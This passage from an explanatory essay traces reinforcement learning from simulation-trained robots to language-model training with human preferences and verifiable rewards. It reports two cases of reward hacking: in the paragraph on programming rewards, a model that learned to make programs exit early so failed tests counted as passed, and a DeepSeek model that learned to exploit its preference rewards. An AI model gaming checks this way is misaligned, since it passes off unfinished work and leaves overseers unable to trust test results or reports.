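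Some of Jordan's recent claims are weaker. In the 2026 interview he doubted that many people would want an AI assistant whispering in their ear all day, and expected them to "turn the damn thing off". The popularity of chatbots is some evidence against this, although most people consult them when they choose to. His comparison of AI with older kinds of engineering is stronger. Electrical engineers had Maxwell's equations to work from, and chemical engineers learned to build plants out of parts that they could test and repair separately. Builders of language models have nothing comparable, and Jordan wrote in 2025 that "we are winging it".

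## Robots trained in simulation, 2016 to 2026: hands, legs and drones

Language models improved mostly without the methods that had won at Atari and Go, so their success could not show whether those methods work outside games. Robots are a better test because roboticists did use those methods, training robots by trial and error to increase a score. To give the robots enough practice, they either ran real ones for months or trained in a simulator and hoped the skill would carry over to real robots.

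### Practice on real arms

Google began with real robots. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (2016), Levine, Pastor and colleagues had between 6 and 14 arms pick objects out of metal bins for two months, which produced over 800,000 attempts. People only turned the arms on and changed the objects. An arm counted a grasp as successful if its fingers stayed more than a centimeter apart after closing. To detect thin objects, it also compared pictures of the bin from before and after it let go.

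A network took a camera image and a proposed movement and predicted the probability that the movement would end in a successful grasp. The program scored 64 candidate movements, drew new candidates similar to the best six, and carried out the best one it found. It repeated this process two to five times a second, so it could correct its mistakes.

On new objects, the arms failed in 20% of attempts, compared with 35% for a hand-designed system and 69% for random movements. In a test where the arms had to empty a bin, the failure rate was 47.5% for a network trained on the first eighth of the practice data and 17.5% for one trained on all of it. Levine and colleagues expected the method to do badly on shelves, because the arms had practiced only above flat surfaces.

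That network mostly learned to sort attempts into successes and failures. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) used full reinforcement learning, four months after Irpan's essay on that method's failures. The program learned a Q function, as DQN had, from 580,000 grasps that seven arms made in about 800 robot hours. An arm earned 1 point if it ended up holding an object above a certain height, and lost 0.05 for each step it took. Random movements would rarely have earned the point, so a simple scripted program, which succeeded 15% to 30% of the time, made the early attempts.

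A policy trained only on recorded grasps picked up new objects 87% of the time. After practicing with 28,000 more grasps of its own, it succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 78% for the 2016 method. The policy had learned to knock over a ketchup bottle to make it easier to grasp, and to adjust its grip when an object slipped. However, the arms put each object back after picking it up, so easy objects stayed available. When an arm had to empty a bin of 28 objects, it succeeded in 76% of 30 attempts, only slightly better than the 2016 method's 72%.

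### Randomizing the simulator

A simulator can supply far more practice, but its physics is approximate, and a policy that learns to depend on the simulator's errors will fail on the real machine. The usual remedy is domain randomization, which trains the policy in many slightly different simulations so that the real world looks like one more variation. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, used it at OpenAI to train a five-fingered robot hand:

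1. They measured the real hand and adjusted the simulator to match it as well as they could.
2. At the start of each attempt, the simulator changed the physics at random. Masses varied by up to 50%, friction by up to 30% and the size of the object by up to 5%.
3. They added problems that the simulator lacked, such as delays, looseness in the motors, lost sensor readings and small random pushes.
4. For the network that interpreted camera images, they varied the colors, lighting and camera positions.
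5. They trained the policy across all these variations and then ran it on the real hand with no further training.

A simple grip shows why this helps. Two fingertips that each press on a block with force F can hold it if

2μF ≥ mg

where μ is the friction coefficient, m is the block's mass and g is gravity. For a 78-gram block and a μ of 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 0.76 newtons. A policy that has practiced only with these values may learn to press barely harder than that. If the real friction is 30% lower, the fingers need 1.09 newtons and the block falls. A policy that has also practiced with heavy and slippery blocks learns to leave a margin.

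A policy with a memory can do better than one that always plans for the worst case, because it can infer from the first few seconds what kind of object it is holding. After OpenAI's policy had handled a simulated block for five seconds, its memory could be used to predict correctly 80% of the time whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

### Turning a block

The hand's task was to turn a block in its palm until it matched a target orientation, and then to do the same for a new target. At each step the reward was

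r = (angle to the target before the step) − (angle after it)

with 5 extra points for reaching the target and a penalty of 20 for dropping the block. A trial ended after 50 turns, a drop or 80 seconds without reaching the target.

Learning this took about 3 years of simulated practice without randomization and about 100 years with it. OpenAI's computers simulated the 100 years in about 50 hours. That was over a thousand times as much practice as the 800 robot hours used to train QT-Opt.

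| Training | Where tested | Median turns in a row |
|---|---|---|
| All randomizations | simulator | 50 |
| All randomizations | real hand | 13 |
| No noise in the position readings | real hand | 8.5 |
| No variation in the physics | real hand | 2 |
| No added delays or similar problems | real hand | 2 |
| No randomization at all | real hand | 0 |

The policy was useless without randomization and fairly good with it, although the real hand still did much worse than the simulated one. The real hand's results also varied widely, from 1 turn to 50 over ten trials. With an eight-sided prism the median was 5 turns, even after further training on that shape, and with a ball the hand never managed more than a few. Andrychowicz and colleagues suspected that the ball was harder because they had not varied the physics of rolling in training, or because a ball was more sensitive to details missing from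 the simulator, such as screw holes in the hand.

They also left out the hand's touch sensors because they could not simulate the readings well. Each fingertip sensor measured the pressure of a fluid, which depended on temperature and the shape of the contact as well as on force. The policy relied on the positions of the block and the fingertips instead.

### The Rubik's cube

In May 2017, OpenAI started trying to get a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. A simulated hand could do it by that July, according to OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019). A real hand could not do it until October 2019.

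In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) used automatic domain randomization to set the ranges of simulated properties, which people had previously chosen. Training starts in a single simulated world. The program regularly sets one property, such as the size of the cube, to the edge of its current range and tests the policy there. The range widens if the policy does well enough and narrows if it does badly. By the end, gravity in the simulator varied between 6 and 14 meters per second squared, although the real value is about 9.8. To cope with such a wide range, a policy has to adjust to the conditions it meets.

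The team trained the policy continuously for several months, which added up to about 13,000 simulated years. They tested it on a scramble that needed 26 quarter turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube, or 43 steps. For convenience they started with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is about equally hard. Each policy had ten trials:

| Training | How the program tracked the cube's faces | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
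|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by people, two weeks | sensors in the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | sensors in the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, several months | sensors in the cube | 60% | 20% |
| The same policy | cameras | 20% | 0% |

Even a small error rate makes a long task likely to fail. A hand that gets each step right 97% of the time has a 51% chance of completing 22 steps in a row, the threshold for half the scramble, and a 27% chance of completing all 43. OpenAI's best results were close to this, so its hand was fairly reliable at a single step.

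Randomization mattered even more for vision. A network trained without it misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulation and by 129 degrees on real images. With randomization, the error was 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images.

The earlier success was fragile. When OpenAI reran its 2018 block policy, the median number of turns fell from 13 to 2. Akkaya and colleagues thought the drop came from changes they had since made to the hand and the simulator. A policy trained with the widest automatically set ranges of simulated conditions reached a median of 42.

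### Marcus's objections

Gary Marcus, the psychologist who had criticized deep learning in 2018, called OpenAI's announcement misleading. *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* (Wiltz, 2019) lists his objections: an existing algorithm worked out the solution, the hand usually failed on the hardest scrambles, the skill did not extend to other objects, and OpenAI had modified both the hand and the cube. Marcus still thought the work was impressive, and suggested "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement learning" as a better title.

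He was right about the algorithm, but OpenAI had not hidden it. It named the method, Kociemba's algorithm, in its announcement, and the paper said that the problem was sensing and control rather than finding the moves. The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's Cube one-handed* argued that building a hand that doesn't drop things is harder than building a program that solves the puzzle. A purpose-built machine at MIT had already solved a cube in 0.38 seconds, so OpenAI's contribution was the hand's dexterity. Roboticist Leslie Kaelbling said in MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube* that she had been "kind of amazed" by the hand's earlier success at turning a block.

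Wojciech Zaremba, who led OpenAI's robotics work, said the team had weaker results without sensors in the cube. Marcus said the success rate on full scrambles without them was zero, and Zaremba answered, "Not true Gary." Marcus was right about the results Akkaya and colleagues reported, in which the hand completed none of ten full scrambles without the sensors. But ten failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 25%, and the hand twice completed half the scramble. The trials without sensors in the cube still used a motion capture system to track markers on the fingertips.

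Marcus's point about other objects was also well supported. The hand kept working when researchers tied some of its fingers together, put a rubber glove on it or poked the cube with a toy giraffe, but the team did not measure success rates in those tests, and the object was always a cube. Akkaya and colleagues had trained each policy for just one task, although Liang and Kurenkov, in *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand*, quote a news report's claim that the robot "approaches new tasks much like a human would".

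### Why OpenAI closed its robotics team

OpenAI stopped its robotics research in October 2020, which Zaremba revealed on a podcast the following July. He still believed in the team's approach to robots. But *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021) quotes him as saying that some components were missing if the goal was artificial general intelligence. He said that when OpenAI set up the team, the company thought it "could go very far with self-generated data and reinforcement learning".

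In VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, Zaremba says the main obstacle was a shortage of data, and that OpenAI could make enormous progress in fields where data was plentiful. In a statement reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Disbands Its Robotics Research Team* (2021), the company adds that reinforcement learning with human feedback was producing faster progress. OpenAI was therefore continuing with reinforcement learning, but had concluded that robots were a slow way to make progress on it.

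OpenAI later returned to robotics. TMTPost's *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026) describes a laboratory that opened in February 2025 and employed about 100 people to collect data while training a robotic arm to do basic household tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, eventually wants everyone to have a personal robot. Hiring so many people to collect data fits Zaremba's explanation that the first team had lacked data.

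### Walking over rough ground

Simulated practice worked much better for legs. The most influential work came from ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, and its four-legged robot ANYmal. The robot's motors were the hardest part to simulate, so in 2019 Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues recorded a few minutes of real motor movements, trained a small network to predict the force that each command would produce, and put that network inside the simulator. With the resulting policy, the robot ran at 1.5 meters per second, 25% faster than its previous record, and could get up after a fall.

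In 2020 Joonho Lee and colleagues trained ANYmal for rough ground in two stages. A teacher policy first learned to walk in simulation with information a real robot wouldn't have, such as the exact shape and slipperiness of the ground under each foot. A student policy then learned to imitate the teacher using only a recent history of the robot's own joint and body movements, which gives indirect evidence about the ground. For example, a foot that stops too early has probably hit a step.

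The simulated ground was always rigid, but the real robot, which used no cameras, walked through mud, snow, loose rubble, thick vegetation and running water. This is strong evidence that the policy had learned something more general than how to walk on its practice terrain. The team that won the 2021 final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground search contest, also used controllers of this kind on its ANYmal robots.

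In 2022 Takahiro Miki and colleagues added vision and trained the policy to walk by feel when the vision sensors were wrong, for example when they mistook tall grass for solid ground. ANYmal then hiked up a hill near Zurich in 31 minutes without falling. The suggested time for people is 35 minutes.

Training also became fast. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues simulated thousands of copies of ANYmal at once on a single graphics chip. A policy for flat ground took under four minutes to train, and one for uneven ground took about twenty. For legged robots, fast simulators largely eliminated the long computing times that Irpan had complained about.

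### Swift against three champions

Drone racing shows how well the methods that won at games can work when the course is known. Pilots wear goggles that show the view from the drone's camera and steer the drone through a series of gates at high speed. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues, mostly at the University of Zurich, presented Swift, a drone that used its onboard camera and computer to race three champions.

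| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover, 2019 Drone Racing League champion | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta, twice winner of an international open | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper, three-time Swiss champion | 9 | 6 |

Swift won 15 of the 25 races and flew the fastest lap sequence, half a second faster than the best human time. Its policy was trained by reinforcement learning in simulation for less than an hour on one workstation. The policy was rewarded mainly for progress toward the next gate, with smaller rewards for keeping the gate in view and flying smoothly, and a penalty for crashing.

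The first simulator was not accurate enough, so Kaufmann and colleagues flew the drone on the real track, measured how its movements and position estimates differed from the simulated ones, added those errors to the simulator and continued training. This made the simulator fit one particular drone and place, which is the opposite of randomizing everything.

The course had seven gates in fixed positions in a hall, and Swift's policy had trained for that layout. The human pilots also had a week to practice on it. But Swift's vision system depended on the hall looking as it had during training, so a change in the lighting could have made it fail. Swift also did not react to its opponent's drone, and four of its ten losses came from collisions with that drone. Human pilots could often keep flying after a crash.

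Swift is still a clear counterexample to the narrow claim that the game methods would do poorly with an imperfect simulator. It learned from a reward and simulated practice, and it won in a physical sport. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology with one forward-facing camera beat former league champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi, on a course its developers had not built.

### Boston Dynamics changes its methods

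Irpan noted in 2018 that Boston Dynamics did not use reinforcement learning for its walking robots. They were the most famous robots in the world, so this was good evidence that reinforcement learning was not yet the best way to build a walking robot.

The remark is now out of date. In 2024 Boston Dynamics described a new controller for Spot, its four-legged commercial robot. A policy trained in simulation sets the parameters of a predictive controller, which still calculates the leg movements. In 2025 the company announced a partnership on reinforcement learning with the Robotics and AI Institute, led by its founder, Marc Raibert. A month later it showed its humanoid robot Atlas running, crawling and doing a cartwheel with policies trained by reinforcement learning, using recordings of human movement as examples.

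### Humanoids, races and rehearsed routines

Humanoid robots are harder to balance than four-legged ones, but similar training works for them. In 2024 Ilija Radosavovic and colleagues at Berkeley ran a policy trained in simulation on Digit, a human-sized robot. Digit walked outdoors over various surfaces through a week of full-day tests without falling.

Humanoid races show rapid progress, although they test motors, batteries and cooling as much as learning. At a half marathon in Beijing in April 2025, six of 21 robots finished, and the winner took 2 hours and 40 minutes. A year later a robot from the phone maker Honor won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human world record of about 57 minutes. People still steered some of its competitors by remote control.

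A robot's dance or martial arts routine usually starts from a recording of a person. In simulation, the policy earns a reward for staying close to the recorded movement despite random pushes and changes in friction. On stage the robot repeats the same routine, but it has to keep adjusting its motor commands to stay upright.

Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, does not count dancing in a static environment as practical work when a robot makes "exactly the same set of moves each time". He also says that walking humanoids are unsafe to stand near and cannot get up after a fall without help. Brooks has experience with humanoids, since his former company Rethink Robotics delivered thousands of upper-body models to factories.

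His point about dancing is fair. The choreography is fixed and the floor is flat, so a good performance is little evidence that the robot could carry a box through a crowded room. A road race also follows a known course. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2025, a running robot knocked over a staff member, which supports his worry about safety.

But the objection doesn't apply to all learned movement. ANYmal had not been trained on the mud and snow it crossed, and Digit walked outdoors without following a recording. Brooks's statement about falls was already too broad when he made it. In 2025 researchers at the University of Illinois trained a Unitree G1, a small humanoid, to get up from its back or its front, which it did on grass, on a slope and in snow.

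A robot can't win at table tennis by repeating a fixed set of moves, because its opponent can send the ball anywhere, although the table, the ball and the rules never change. In 2024 a Google DeepMind arm, trained largely in simulation, won 13 of 29 matches against people. It beat all the beginners and just over half of the intermediate players, but none of the advanced ones. In 2026 Sony AI's robot Ace won three of five matches against elite players and lost both of its matches against professionals.

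### Why hands fell behind

Results differed for legs, drones and hands partly because each involves a different kind of contact. A racing drone touches only air. A walking robot touches the ground at a few points, the ground mostly stays still, and the robot can correct a bad step with the next one. A hand touches an object in many places at once, and the object moves in response. A small difference in friction can determine whether the object slips, and one slip may end the task. OpenAI's simulator also treated everything as rigid, while real fingertips and many household objects deform.

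Rewards are easier to reuse for walking. Many walking policies train with a term like

r = exp[ −4(v − v*)² ]

where v* is the speed that the robot should reach, in meters per second, and v is its actual speed. A robot that should walk at 1 meter per second and manages 0.8 earns 0.85 out of a possible 1. The designers add penalties for falling and for jerky movements, but the same reward works on grass, stairs and snow.

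*DeXtreme* (2022), a later project that trained a robot hand entirely in simulation to turn a cube, shows how specific a reward for handling objects can be. The reward at each step includes 1/(d + 0.1), where d is the remaining angle to the target in radians, so this term rises from 0.9 at one radian to 5 at a tenth of a radian. The reward function also adds 250 for reaching the target and subtracts points for letting the cube drift, for large actions, for sudden changes in the joint targets and for fast finger movements. None of this would help a hand open a jar or fold a shirt. For those tasks, someone would have to write another reward and find a way to measure progress, which is hard when the fingers hide the object from the cameras.

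Objects also vary more than ground does. A program can generate endless hills and steps from a grid of heights, and randomizing the friction covers much of the remaining difference between surfaces. Bags, cables, fruit and shirts are harder to generate because each needs its own shape, weight and softness in the simulator. QT-Opt avoided this problem by training on about a thousand real objects, but it learned only to pick them up.

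## Reinforcement learning returns on top of language models, 2022 to 2026

Robot hands lagged partly because someone had to write a separate reward for each task. The problem was worse for conversation, since nobody can write a formula for a good answer. From 2022, developers of language models trained a network to predict which answers people would prefer and used its predictions as the reward. From 2024, they also trained language models on problems whose answers a program can check. Both methods needed pretraining first, because a reward can only strengthen good answers that the model already gives occasionally.

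### Learning from human preferences

GPT-3 had learned to predict web text, so it often failed to do what users asked. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI turned it into InstructGPT with the help of 40 contractors:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
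2. For 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers. A second network, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the answers they preferred.
3. The model answered another 31,000 prompts, and the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO adjusted it to earn higher scores from the reward model.

The reward model's scores for two answers, A and B, give a predicted probability that a person prefers A:

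P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the predicted chance that a contractor prefers A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the contractors' choices. During the third step, OpenAI also subtracted a penalty when the model's answers differed too much from those of the imitation stage, for which the reward model's scores were more reliable.

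The contractors preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The largest InstructGPT beat GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. InstructGPT also won about 73% of comparisons with a model that had only been through the imitation step, which is a better measure of what reinforcement learning added. On tasks such as summarizing, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). The training lowered its scores on some standard language tests, including SQuAD, but OpenAI mostly avoided this by mixing ordinary text prediction into the third step.

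### Karpathy's complaint in August 2024

OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, and by 2024 it was a routine part of building a chatbot. Andrej Karpathy, who had compared Go with robot grasping in 2017, thought it hardly counted as reinforcement learning. In his post *RLHF is just barely RL* (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback), he imagined training AlphaGo this way. People would say which of two Go positions they preferred. A network would learn to imitate this "vibe check" from perhaps 100,000 comparisons, and the program would then learn to reach positions that the network scored highly.

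Karpathy gave two reasons why training a Go program with a reward model based on people's impressions of positions would fail. First, a position that looks good to people may not lead to a win. Second, and worse, the program would soon find strange positions that the reward model scored highly by mistake, because its training data contained nothing like them. Language models trained for too long had the same problem. One might answer many prompts with "The the the the the the" because the reward model for some reason rated it as excellent. Developers therefore stopped training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps, whereas AlphaGo could keep improving for as long as it played.

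He still thought the method useful, since most people can pick the best of several poems about paperclips more easily than they can write one. But he said nobody had convincingly shown true reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale. A game of Go has a winner, and he could not see what would count as winning when summarizing an article or telling a joke.

### Answers that a program can check

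Five weeks later, OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the best high school mathematicians in the United States, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised o1's score to 83%. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes o1's improvement over GPT-4o to large-scale reinforcement learning. The score rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason. In blind comparisons, people strongly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some ordinary writing tasks.

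OpenAI said little about how it had trained o1. The general approach, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model with an automatic check. Nathan Lambert, one of the researchers who coined the term, gives simple examples in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If the problem is to add up the primes below 20, a program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. If the problem is to write a function, the program runs it on test cases.

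Developers had found a large area of language, including mathematics and programming, where an answer can be checked as right or wrong, much as a game of Go is won or lost, but this did not answer Karpathy's question about jokes.

### DeepSeek's group-relative update

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a full method and released the model's weights. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used an algorithm that the company had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO normally needs an extra network, often as large as the language model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. DeepSeek's algorithm drops this network. It has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt with the others:

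Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where rᵢ is the reward for attempt i. Training makes an attempt more likely if its A is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the model tries a problem 8 times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, for each correct attempt and about −0.58 for each wrong one. If only one attempt had been correct, its A would have been +2.65, so a rare success counts for more. If all 8 had been right or all 8 wrong, every A would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem. The algorithm also limits how much one update can change the probability of an answer.

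Every word in an attempt gets the same score, A, so when a model makes two false starts and then finds the answer, training strengthens the false starts too. Karpathy complained about this on a podcast in October 2025, comparing it to "sucking supervision through a straw" because thousands of words of work produce a single number at the end.

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying the algorithm directly to a pretrained model, without first training it on worked solutions. The model earned reward only for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning in the required format. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers. Its answers got longer during training, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. At one stage it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often.

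R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per step, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. AlphaGo Zero played a similar number of games, 4.9 million, in its three-day run. But AlphaGo Zero started from random play, while R1-Zero started from a model already trained on 14.8 trillion words and pieces of words. Guo and colleagues note that this text included a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

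R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning, ordinary writing data, and a last round of reinforcement learning that combined automatic checks with reward models:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 before the last round | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces programming rating | 1,444 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
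| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 30.3% | 24.9% | 30.1% |
| Preferred answers to everyday requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

Training with automatic checks alone had given the model nearly all of its skill at AIME problems, but had not taught it to write answers that people would want to read. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because longer training with them taught the model to exploit them, which was the problem Karpathy had described.

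By December 2025 Karpathy's view had changed. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes him as calling reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards "the de facto new major stage" of training. Karpathy added that models trained this way develop strategies that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations. In 2016 Yann LeCun had compared intelligence to a cake in which reinforcement learning was only the cherry. Lambert writes that reinforcement learning has since become an essential part of the best models.

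### Mathematics and programming by Irpan's conditions

Mathematics and programming meet most of the conditions that Irpan listed in 2018 for reinforcement learning to succeed, while everyday writing and advice meet few:

| Condition | Competition mathematics | Programming with tests | Writing and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly unlimited experience | yes | yes, but large programs are slow to test | no, if people have to judge |
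| A simplified problem | yes, with one final answer | often, if the task is well specified | no |
| Self-play | not needed | not needed | no winner |
| A clean reward that is hard to cheat | yes for the answer, no for the reasoning | only if the tests are thorough | no |
| Frequent reward | no, only at the end | sometimes, for each test passed | only if people rate each part |

Rewards in mathematics are as rare as in Go, but pretraining makes this tolerable. Before reinforcement learning, R1-Zero had a 15.6% chance of solving an average AIME problem. If it had that chance on every problem, at least one of 16 attempts would succeed 93% of the time. A network writing random words would practically never succeed. According to Lambert, several sources suggest that this kind of training only became practical with the leading models of about 2024, so earlier models may have been too weak.

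The reward in programming is easier to cheat. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that learned during training to make a program exit early so that tests it had not passed would count as passed. Testing was also slow, so DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on real software projects for R1. Guo and colleagues report that R1 was not much better at such projects than the company's previous model.

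Other tasks don't meet Irpan's conditions because their results arrive late or depend on judgment. It may take years to learn whether a business plan works, and experts can disagree about whether an essay is good. For such tasks, Guo and colleagues relied on human examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, and they called scaling up the reinforcement learning an open challenge. A physical robot meets fewer of the conditions than a model that writes code, because each of the robot's attempts happens in real time.

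The skeptics' narrow claim about the game methods therefore still mostly holds, because developers succeeded by finding problems whose solutions could be scored exactly. But their success also showed that such problems are far more common and more valuable outside games than most people had assumed.

### Contest results and longer tasks

In mathematics, the methods used for Go applied most directly to formal proofs, which are written in a language that lets a program check every step. DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to write such proofs by a method modeled on AlphaZero's. In July 2024, it and a geometry program together scored 28 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, one point below a gold medal. People had translated the problems into the formal language, and some solutions took days. A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved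 five of the six problems, a gold-medal score, writing their proofs in English within the contest's time limits. By 2026, mathematicians were also using language models to help prove new results.

OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 world finals of the main university programming contest, where the best human team solved 11. In March 2025 the evaluator METR had estimated, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, that the length of tasks the leading models could finish, measured by the time people need to do them, was doubling about every seven months. By late 2026 the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

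Developers have not published enough to show how much of this progress comes from reinforcement learning. Pretraining has improved as well.

### Whether the training adds new abilities

AlphaGo Zero found strategies that no human game had taught it. Tsinghua University researchers doubted that verifiable rewards did the same for language models. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning by giving both many tries at each problem. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each try solves it at least once in k tries with probability

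1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

so a 2% chance per try becomes a 99.4% chance over 256 tries. If the trained model had learned something new, it should still be ahead when both models get 256 tries.

It was not. On competition-level problems that a model with 7 billion weights had not trained on, the results were:

| Training steps | Average success per try | Solved within 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
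| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's success rate per try but slightly reduced the number of problems it could solve at all. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in problems with pictures. On the 2024 AIME, the original model eventually solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read many of the original model's solutions to the hardest problems and found at least one sound solution for most of those problems.

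They suggested that pretraining both makes reinforcement learning possible and limits it. A language model has vastly more possible outputs than a Go program has moves, so nearly everything it tries resembles text it has already learned to write. Anything very different is usually nonsense and earns no reward. Training then makes the familiar approaches that work more common and the others rarer. A model could get past its limits by imitating a stronger model's solutions, which improved its results however many tries it was given.

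Another experiment from 2025 supports the idea that models already had much of the skill before reinforcement learning. Rulin Shao and colleagues gave random rewards to a mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and its score on a standard test still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. But random rewards did little for models from other families. Yue and colleagues tested mostly Qwen models, so it is harder to know how widely their result applies.

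Their runs were also short and their models small. The run in the table lasted 450 steps, against 10,400 for R1-Zero, which started from a model with 671 billion weights. Later in 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. It learned to solve some problems that the original model had failed to solve no matter how many tries it got. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) is a direct reply, arguing that models can go beyond their starting point if they train on problems in a suitable order.

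*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) partly reconciles these results. Its experiments used artificial problems, so the researchers knew exactly what each model had been trained on. Reinforcement learning produced new ability when the problems were just beyond what the model could already do, but not when they were easy or far too hard. Pretraining also had to include at least a little relevant material.

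The dispute can matter less to users than it seems. A model that is right once in 256 tries is useful only to someone who can recognize the right answer, and most people asking a question cannot. Making good answers more frequent is a large practical gain even if it creates no new ability. A new proof doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities, because a model can reach a result that nobody has written down by combining steps it learned from text.

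### Sutton's case for starting from experience

In 2025 Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who had led the AlphaGo project, published the essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They argued that imitating people cannot take a system far beyond what people know. A system that had learned to reason from human texts 5,000 years ago might have explained physics through spirits, and it would have needed to make predictions and test them to do better. Silver and Sutton wanted agents that learn continuously over years from the measurable effects of their actions. A health assistant, for example, might earn reward for improving its user's sleep and resting heart rate. The Decoder connects the essay to Karpathy's call for objective rewards.

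Sutton went further in an interview that September. He said that language models learn what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that without a goal in the world they can't tell whether they are right. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them eventually.

AlphaGo Zero's success without human games is good evidence for Sutton's view. But even random play in Go produces a winner, whereas random text almost never contains a correct proof, so a language program starting from nothing would have almost no successes to learn from. Karpathy replied that animals don't start from nothing either. A zebra can run soon after birth because much of that ability evolved, and he saw pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution. Silver and Sutton's health assistant would also face the difficulties Irpan had described, since heart rates change slowly and for many reasons.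 No one has yet built a system that learned mainly from its own experience and can match the leading language models at general tasks.

### Ord on the cost of more training

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in October 2025 that improving language models through reinforcement learning takes rapidly increasing amounts of computing power. He compared the two charts that OpenAI had published with o1. Letting a model reason for 100 times as long typically raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%. Getting the same improvement from reinforcement learning appeared to take 10,000 times as much training. In general, if a gain takes x times as much reasoning, getting it from reinforcement learning takes about x² times as much training.

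The early gains were cheap because developers had started with so little reinforcement learning. Ord guessed that it added only about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models. By July 2025, a chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had used as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. At that level, ten times as much reinforcement learning would multiply the total training cost by 5.5. Ord concluded that the cheap gains were nearly over and that future progress would depend more on letting models reason for longer, which costs money every time someone uses them.

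Ord based his estimate on a few charts from OpenAI, some with the numbers removed from one axis, and mostly on results from one kind of exam. The estimate also describes what happens when developers add computing power without improving their methods. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, attributes 18 months of OpenAI's progress to reinforcement learning and related training on a single pretrained model. Ord expected slower progress partly because he thought the growth of pretraining had stalled as well. He could be right about how much computing power an improvement requires with the methods of 2025 and still be wrong about the pace of progress, if developers find methods that need less.

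### Models that learn to please the grader

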